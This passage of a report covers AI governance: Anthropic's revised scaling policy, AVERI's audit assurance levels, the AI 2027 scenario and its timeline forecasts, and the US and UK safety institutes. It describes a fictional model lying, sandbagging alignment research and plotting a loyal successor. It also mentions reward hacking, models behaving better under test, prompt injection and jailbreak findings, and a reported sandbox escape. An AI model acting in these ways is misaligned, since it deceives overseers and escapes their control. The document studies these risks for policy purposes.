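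Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers highly capable models and the company has redacted so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may criticise it publicly as long as they protect confidential information. In April, Anthropic gave the power to request reviews and approve reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect part of the company's board.

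#### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund were most concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a pledge to pause would have attracted public scrutiny, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to governments. They doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risks while justifying a release would draw the same reaction. They also argued that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation.

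On balance, though, Williams and Freund came to see the new policy more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and earlier versions contained an escape clause. The first version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second extended it to cases where any rival was on track to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They therefore preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

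Other critics object less to the decision than to how Anthropic had described the old policy. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company is accountable for making promises it was inevitably going to break, even if breaking them is right.

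The escape clause is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its written policy, but a poor one against Zvi's complaint, because the employees who described the policy as binding rarely seem to have mentioned the clause. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. He wanted them to push companies to prepare safeguards, give lawmakers something to build on and create agreement about the risks. The jailbreak work supports the first of these, and companies can feel that pressure without a binding pledge. But it will now be harder to persuade the public and competitors that Anthropic would give up a lead for safety.

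### AVERI and its assurance levels

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. It says no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of outside review it wants. Brundage and his cofounders started AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to help change that. When AVERI launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought for its first two years, according to Kahn.

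In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank trying to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Its role is to design audits and build support for them, while other organisations carry them out. METR does far more investigating than AVERI.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and coauthors from dozens of organisations, proposes that auditors check developers' claims about safety and security, and compare their systems and practices with relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information for both tasks. The paper argues that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the important details confidential, and that the public would often need an expert to interpret them anyway.

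They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses AI internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. Testing one model before release would not reveal, for instance, that a manager had overruled the safety team.

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), because the word "audited" could describe anything from a week of interviews to years of inspection. With each level, auditors get more access and do a more comprehensive assessment, so confidence in the result rises from limited at the lowest level to very high at the highest.

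- AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of an AI system. It supports a limited conclusion, roughly that the company's claims held up against the evidence the auditor could examine in that period. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more access and a broader assessment, so readers can rely on the conclusion more heavily. It is still well short of proof against a company determined to mislead the auditor.
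- AAL-3 goes further on both counts and supports stronger conclusions than AAL-2.
- AAL-4 is continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss it as "treaty-grade", which would mean that governments that don't trust each other could rely on it.

Suppose a company claims that its monitoring system catches misbehaving AI agents. In a short audit, outsiders could attack the system and read the records the company gave them. They might conclude that it worked reasonably well that month. With more access, they could compare the records with other evidence and ask whether staff act on the warnings. To reach the highest level, they would have to keep checking as the system changed and make sure nobody had hidden or altered the records.

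The 2026 investigations were far from the top of this scale. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only weeks, so it couldn't show what happened after the investigators left.

Rozenshtein and Brundage call the danger of deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI company could deceive auditors in a similar way. The problem is worse with AI, because a model may also behave better during tests without any instruction from the company.

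#### Do audits only check paperwork?

A common objection to audits is that they check whether a company followed its procedures but show little about whether its product is safe. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, an outside party reviews about once a year whether the company kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the company could pass even if its model were dangerous.

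AVERI replies that auditors should test a company's claims against internal evidence and examine its systems as well as its documents. The assurance levels would also make a superficial audit easier to recognise, since a company with an AAL-1 audit could not honestly claim the confidence that comes with AAL-4.

This is a good answer to the charge that audits must be superficial, but it doesn't give auditors better tests than the companies have. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still couldn't determine how much they would help someone make a weapon. An auditor with the same evidence would probably have to report the same uncertainty, which would still be useful, particularly if the company had sounded more confident in public.

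Companies also have little reason to volunteer for the more demanding levels. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could push them towards audits even without a legal requirement. Both could lose money if an AI system fails, but neither would bear most of the losses from a global catastrophe, so they may accept much less than AAL-4.

### What the law requires so far

Legislators have adopted the written policies more quickly than the audits. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act require or expect frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund write that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim, and its first policy credits Christiano and ARC Evals. This is the best-documented way that former OpenAI researchers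 influenced AI law, although their influence came through the companies.

A company that publishes a framework still reports on its own compliance. Illinois SB 315 would address this with annual audits from 2028. California AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which could help companies and the public find out who does audits, but a registry alone doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. Brundage's proposal for audits of whole companies clearly resembles the Illinois measure, but the resemblance isn't evidence that AVERI shaped it. California legislators introduced AB 1405 in early 2025, almost a year before AVERI's public launch.

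Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though a company that dismissed its auditor might embarrass itself and anger the White House.

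## Forecasting by scenario: the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads, tries to estimate how much time is left to set up safety policies, audits and laws. It publishes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, with dates and numbers that people can check later, and maintains a mathematical model of when AI will take over AI research. Good forecasts could give governments more time to prepare, but bad or misunderstood ones could make things worse.

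### Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI

At OpenAI, Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and on evaluating dangerous capabilities. He resigned in 2024 because he thought the company was acting for profit and power, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's account of an interview with him (*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*). OpenAI wanted him to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising the company. He refused, which put about $2 million of his shares at risk.

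After the story spread online and employees objected, OpenAI backed down and let him keep the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he means what he says, though it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. The terms also mattered for everyone else who left, because if criticising a former employer costs people most of their savings, the public will mainly hear from those who can afford the loss.

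In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the dangers of AI aren't illegal yet. They asked AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
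- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism by current and former staff;
- not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed. The problem behind the letter also remains, since OpenAI still chooses which of its staff Apollo can talk to under the November 2026 agreements.

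### Writing *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published on 3 April 2025. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on feedback from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the result to make it more engaging.

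People paid attention partly because of a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and training runs costing $100 million. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* concedes. Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) finds that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up but most of his political and cultural ones didn't.

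The title of *AI 2027* caused a lot of confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI at the time, but that their medians (the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance) were somewhat later. Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely to come true, but a vague one would be harder to learn from or prove wrong.

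The method also tends to produce early dates. Suppose a forecast has three stages, each of which will most likely take six months but will take a year on average, because a stage can run over by years but can't finish more than six months early. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage writes a story that lasts 18 months, when the average is three years. It's reasonable to write a scenario this way, but a policymaker who reads only the scenario would probably expect events too soon.

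### From automated coding to two endings

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In late 2025 it is building a model called Agent-1, which needs about 200 times as much computation as GPT-4 did. OpenBrain wants its models to be good at AI research, so it uses them on its own work first. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help.

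In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in early 2027. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, writes code better than the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs huge numbers of copies of it. This speeds up research several times over, but less than the number of copies suggests, because experiments still need computing power and somebody still has to decide which ones to run. By September, Agent-4 is better than people at choosing experiments too, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

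Training gives the models the wrong goals. OpenBrain rewards them for results that look good, so they learn to look good, sometimes by lying. Agent-4's goals become succeeding at its tasks and advancing AI, and it treats OpenBrain's safety rules as an obstacle. Its human supervisors can no longer follow its work, so they rely on Agent-3 to watch it. The supervisors become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some alignment research, which suggests it had been failing on purpose. Agent-4 is also designing its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

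When a whistleblower leaks these findings, a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it because China is only months behind. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the trust of politicians and the military, makes a sham peace with China's AI and eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The United States gets a superintelligence that follows instructions, but a handful of people control it.

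Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then added the other branch to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

Automated coding, the first link of this chain, has the most evidence behind it. The step from there to very fast research depends on how much coding was slowing researchers down. The step to misaligned successors depends on training going wrong in a particular way and on nobody fixing it in time, so someone could accept the scenario's dates and still reject its endings. METR's cheating results make such misalignment less far-fetched than it seemed in 2025, but a model that exploits a scoring program is still a long way from one that plots to control its successor.

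### How the forecasting model works

The AI Futures Project built a model to estimate when coding would be automated in its scenario. It has revised the model several times, but the basic version had four steps.

1. Start with METR's time horizon at 80% success and estimate how quickly it is doubling.
2. Choose the horizon at which AI could replace human programmers. Recent versions call this milestone the "automated coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
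3. Work out how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) a model with that horizon would need, and when companies will have it.
4. Add a multiplier for AI's own contribution to research, so that later progress takes less time.

A simplified example skips the third step and extrapolates the horizon directly. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has an 80% horizon of about three hours. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The horizon then has to grow 667-fold, which is about 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the automated coder arrives about 38 months later, around the middle of 2029. It arrives in August 2028 if each doubling takes three months, and in late 2031 if each takes seven, as in METR's first estimate of the trend.

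If AI makes research go twice as fast (a multiplier of two) after five doublings, when the horizon reaches 96 hours, the remaining doublings take two months each instead of four. The date then moves from mid-2029 to about September 2028.

The size of the multiplier depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can speed up. METR (2026) gives a simple formula in its work on the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. If AI multiplies the amount of code by M, and researchers spend a share β of their time coding, then research speeds up by:

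U = M^β

With eight times as much code and half of researchers' time spent on coding, research goes √8 (about 2.8) times as fast. The formula pessimistically assumes that AI helps with nothing else. METR compares the formula to the way the AI Futures Project combines researchers' labour with computing power. In both cases, a large increase in one input gives a much smaller increase in output.

### The trouble with the curve

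Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Raising the target in the example from one working year to ten delays the date by 13 months, even with a fixed doubling time of four months. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project called this uncertainty a "huge" weakness and said it wasn't clear that any finite horizon would be right.

The shape of the curve caused even more argument. The 2025 model gave a lot of weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. But the mathematics is very sensitive to this assumption. If the first doubling takes five months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes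 infinite on the same date whether it starts at three seconds or three hours, and any target is reached by then. Critics objected in 2025 that this assumption largely determined the forecast.

The curve on the graph shared to promote the forecast was also wrong, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) admit in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. By early 2026, actual time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model that matched the scenario's dates. The correction makes the forecast's record look better, which is a reason to check it carefully, and Lifland and Kokotajlo have published both curves on one graph so that readers can compare them.

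Forecasters inside the project disagreed as well. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected AI that codes better than any human to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected. The model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland pushed his own median back to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model that he hadn't found. He now thinks 2030 was closer to right.

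#### A simpler method

In August the project added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors like best, extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means AI makes no difference.

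Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. The results of the simple version, counting from August 2026, are:

| Doubling time | Months needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
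| 7 months | 30 | Early 2029 |

The target matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The starting value is the weak point. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from METR's follow-up to its trial with developers, as something like a lower bound. With that starting value, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

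The doubling time, the most important number in the model, is uncertain too. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, employees' guesses of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo used his judgment to arrive at five months, adjusting for an unusually strong new model and deferring partly to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

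All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. They say they tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his parameters.

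### How the predictions have done

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent LessWrong review from September 2025, found that reality was only about a month behind the scenario. The predictions it checked were easy, since they covered only the scenario's first few months.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own grades of the scenario's predictions in February 2026. They compared the pace of progress on each measure with the scenario's, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. The combined figure was about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though they thought that method was worse.

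The best score in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The AI Futures Project judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would struggle to find widespread use in 2025.

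Their estimate rose to about 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The August update also lists some clearly wrong predictions. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which hasn't happened as far as the authors know. They say their worst error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen.

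Second Thoughts, a blog, argues that the 65% figure is too generous because it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centre construction. The forecasters' own estimate of uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, was 17% of the predicted value, and uplift is much closer to what the forecast is about. One of them replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario, which is fair evidence of usefulness but doesn't show much about research speed. The forecasters had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so part of the shortfall existed from the start. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also puts AI agents far below the scenario's curve.

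### The forecasts move to 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their medians later after *AI 2027* came out, then earlier again. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The later rows of this table use a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers with no AI.

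| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

After the August update, the two men's forecasts still differed by more than a year, although they share an office, a model and most of their evidence. A reader pointed out that the forecasts weren't getting closer even as the supposed date approached. One of the authors agreed and said it was causing him "angst".

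Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They reach this result by working out how much of the speedup comes from AI, which METR guessed was about 80%. Eighty per cent of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. In *AI 2027*, AI doesn't speed up progress that much until five months later. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

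A 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress also requires nearly three times as much effective labour if output rises with the square root of researchers' labour, as in METR's example for coding.

The update uses several methods to turn this into a date:

- Extrapolating the recent growth in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.
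- Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only the model's simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

The last method unsurprisingly gives the earliest date, because it discards all but the most extreme of the model's runs. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speedup of only 1.2 in May.

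Lifland and colleagues say METR's report changed their minds more than any other source. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speedup as low as 1.3. Eighty per cent of that speedup is a factor of about 1.2, which would have been unremarkable. Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from narrowing the range. It's also odd that uplift was among the measures furthest behind the scenario in August but was five months ahead of it in November. AI may have improved that quickly, but it seems more likely that at least one of the two measurements was badly wrong.

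The forecast also depends on research taste, and the evidence on that conflicts. In August the forecasters cited an unpublished evaluation in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Models did poorly on the judgment tasks in METR's update of 20 November. If taste on checkable problems doesn't carry over to deciding what to work on, 2027 is too early.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, but less far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a serious possibility as the baseline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Both think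 the gap matters less than it seems, because even a 20% chance calls for a plan.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The plan is another scenario, but the project presents it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its six named authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In the story, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

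Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the core of Plan A as an arms control deal. The United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, so each could take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Each side must be able to check on the other, so under Plan A companies would open their research and data centres to outside scientists and inspectors, who could also spot dangerous methods early. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread advanced AI across more companies and countries so that no single group ends up in control. This is a response to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which people survive but a small committee runs the world.

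In the slowdown, AI development stops for years at about the level of top human experts, which is still enough to double the economy roughly every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, and the government taxes the income from automation and pays people directly.

The case for Plan A doesn't require certainty that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe on the present course at about 70%, and a much lower number would still justify a delay if the deal worked. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want faster AI development, rejected the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed Kokotajlo about it as a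 policy roadmap.

Readers who already worry about AI had more practical doubts. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that Tremlett opened with *AI 2040* (2026), one commenter said he had always struggled to see who such scenarios were for, and doubted that politicians would care. On LessWrong, another argued that governments willing to sign this deal might as well dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips, since it's easier to find a chip factory than to notice a forbidden improvement in an algorithm. This objection is serious because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects as the decade went on.

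In July, Plan A assumed that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If the November forecast is right, the two governments now have only about a year to negotiate a treaty of a kind that has never existed. Lifland and colleagues now want the companies to pause first and the governments to agree afterwards. They add that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

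### Do vivid forecasts feed the race?

*AI 2027* could encourage the race it warns about. It tells governments that superintelligence may be only two or three years away, that whoever has it will dominate everyone else, and that China is a few months behind. An official who believes all three might decide to spend more and regulate less.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aim for accuracy. They also invited disagreement and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. That was their intent, but the objection is about what readers do. In the race ending, the committee continues on the grounds that China will catch up, and everyone dies as a result. Readers who accept that outcome have a strong reason to slow down, but those who think the alignment problem is overblown are left with a story about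 a close contest with China.

The scenario's most prominent known reader is US Vice President JD Vance, who told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He plainly understood both the danger of AI and the race with China. But American politicians were worried about Chinese AI long before the scenario came out in April 2025, so his answer doesn't show that reading it changed his mind.

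The scenario probably had little effect on the companies. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all already predicted AGI within five years, and that Altman had said OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence. Kokotajlo said in an interview that these executives are afraid a rival who gets there first could become a dictator. If he is right, they had a reason to race that didn't depend on the scenario.

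The objection is more convincing about China. Kokotajlo's technical predictions have been much better than his political ones, and *AI 2027* was wrong about the merger of China's AI companies, among other things. Yet the threat from China drives the committee's fatal decision. Officials who trust the scenario because it was right about coding agents may trust its geopolitics more than the record supports. Kokotajlo seems to see this danger. He and Erdil agreed in their conversation that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

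Publishing forecasts of short timelines can also backfire if they are wrong. The project said in August that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments slow down and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast won't have been tested, but many people will remember only the year in the title. That could make officials less willing to listen to the next warning. But if the project kept quiet and its forecast was right, governments would lose what little time they have to prepare.

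## Former OpenAI researchers in the US and British government institutes

To prepare for fast AI progress, governments need to know what the newest models can do. In November 2023 the United States and Britain each launched an institute to test them. Christiano became head of safety at the American institute in 2024, while Irving and Leung took senior technical posts at the British one. The institutes started with much the same job and tested their first unreleased models together. Three years later, the American one had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

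### What a government tester can do

Suppose someone wants to test whether a model would help a hostile state build a nuclear weapon. A good test concentrates on the steps that weapons programmes find hardest, and much of that knowledge is secret. METR's staff can't write those questions or reliably mark the answers. Government testers can work with colleagues who have security clearances. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI's agreements with AI companies allow testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across government can take part. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI.)

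A government institute can also sign standing agreements. CAISI's agreements cover models before and after release, while METR has had to negotiate the terms of each investigation. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so it can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. This advantage is limited, since OpenAI also gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails.

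Leung works at UK AISI and also advises the British prime minister on AI, so she can quickly explain a worrying result to him without publishing it first.

Neither institute had any legal power over AI companies when it was founded, so it couldn't make a company hand over a model or internal records, or stop a release. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* says CAISI's authority still "rests on voluntary cooperation rather than law". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, share the data with the public and prescribe national standards. The AI institutes can test a model, but the company can release it even if the results are bad.

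### Christiano's appointment

Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April 2024. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he would design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for "capabilities of national security concern". He would also advise on how to run such tests and reduce the risks identified.

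A month earlier, journalists citing anonymous sources had reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign because of Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members think that AI could wipe out humanity. The staff reportedly worried that an appointee with these views would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity.

The worry was reasonable, because NIST's influence depends on people trusting its measurements, and a head of safety has a lot of say over which dangers get measured. But Christiano was one of several executives under a director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the others included a Stanford political scientist and a former manager of government research programmes on social science and AI. His stated duties didn't mention AI takeover. The first tests the institute published covered biology, hacking and programming,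 and they show little sign that he steered NIST towards his own concerns.

Another problem was that he would be testing the products of people he knew, because he had run a team at OpenAI and started the evaluation group that became METR. But few people without that kind of background had tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

### The first joint tests

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on risks. It planned to work with UK AISI on its feedback to the companies.

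The institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with models already public. The comparison matters because even a high-scoring model adds little to the risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

Both models were tested on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For hacking, the American testers used 40 publicly available challenges. Claude solved 13 and o1 solved 18, while the best comparison model in each case solved 14. Three of the challenges o1 solved were cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved, but its lead of four challenges is small for a test of that size. In the American tests of software and AI development, Claude averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best of the older models.

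The testers also tried to get past Claude's safeguards, and jailbreaks that were already public worked in most cases. This was probably the most useful finding for anyone worried about misuse, but the institutes published it in November, about four weeks after Anthropic had released the model. They had limited time and resources, and they didn't judge whether either model was safe to release.

### From safety to standards

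In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes his complaint that censorship and regulations had been "used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept testing models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) points out, though many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

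In September 2025, in one of its first big evaluations after the change, CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in the material they were working on. An attacker could, for example, hide an instruction in an email that an agent will read. Christiano's team was supposed to run security tests of this kind, although this one also suited an administration that wanted customers to choose American AI.

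By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says these build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan. Later in May, according to The Next Web, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the testing agreement with the three companies and did not explain why.

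Most of those 40 evaluations are not public. Those that journalists and members of Congress cite mostly cover Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* lists assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and adds that CAISI has revealed little about its methods. This pattern could have a political explanation or a practical one. Anyone can download these Chinese models, so CAISI can test them and publish the results without a company's permission. Tests of unreleased American models depend on private access, which the companies might withdraw if CAISI embarrassed them.

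CAISI and UK AISI still work together. In July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop or carry out cyberattacks. Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, quotes this finding. It also cites a report that the model escaped another tester's closed environment in August and reached the open internet.

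CAISI's tests may also need to change now that companies sell agents. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. He said older methods would check whether an agent had booked the right flight but not what it did along the way. An agent could pass after making a serious mistake, such as entering someone else's card details and then correcting them.

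### The directors who left in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead CAISI. Mitchell confirms that Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenAI's superalignment team, he led a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. He would have been the first former OpenAI researcher to run the centre.

Axios reported that Burns was pushed out after four days. Commerce officials gave Mitchell a milder account, saying Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department "decided to move in a different direction". Both accounts can be true, since new government employees are often still completing paperwork after four days. They differ mainly on whether to call his departure a dismissal.

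The officials didn't say why they changed their minds. The Next Web reports that Burns lost the job over his ties to Anthropic, and the timing makes this plausible. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and the defence secretary had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". If Burns's ties were the reason, it is a bad sign for any institute that needs people who know how frontier models work, because most such people have worked for one of a few companies, and the next dispute could be with a different one.

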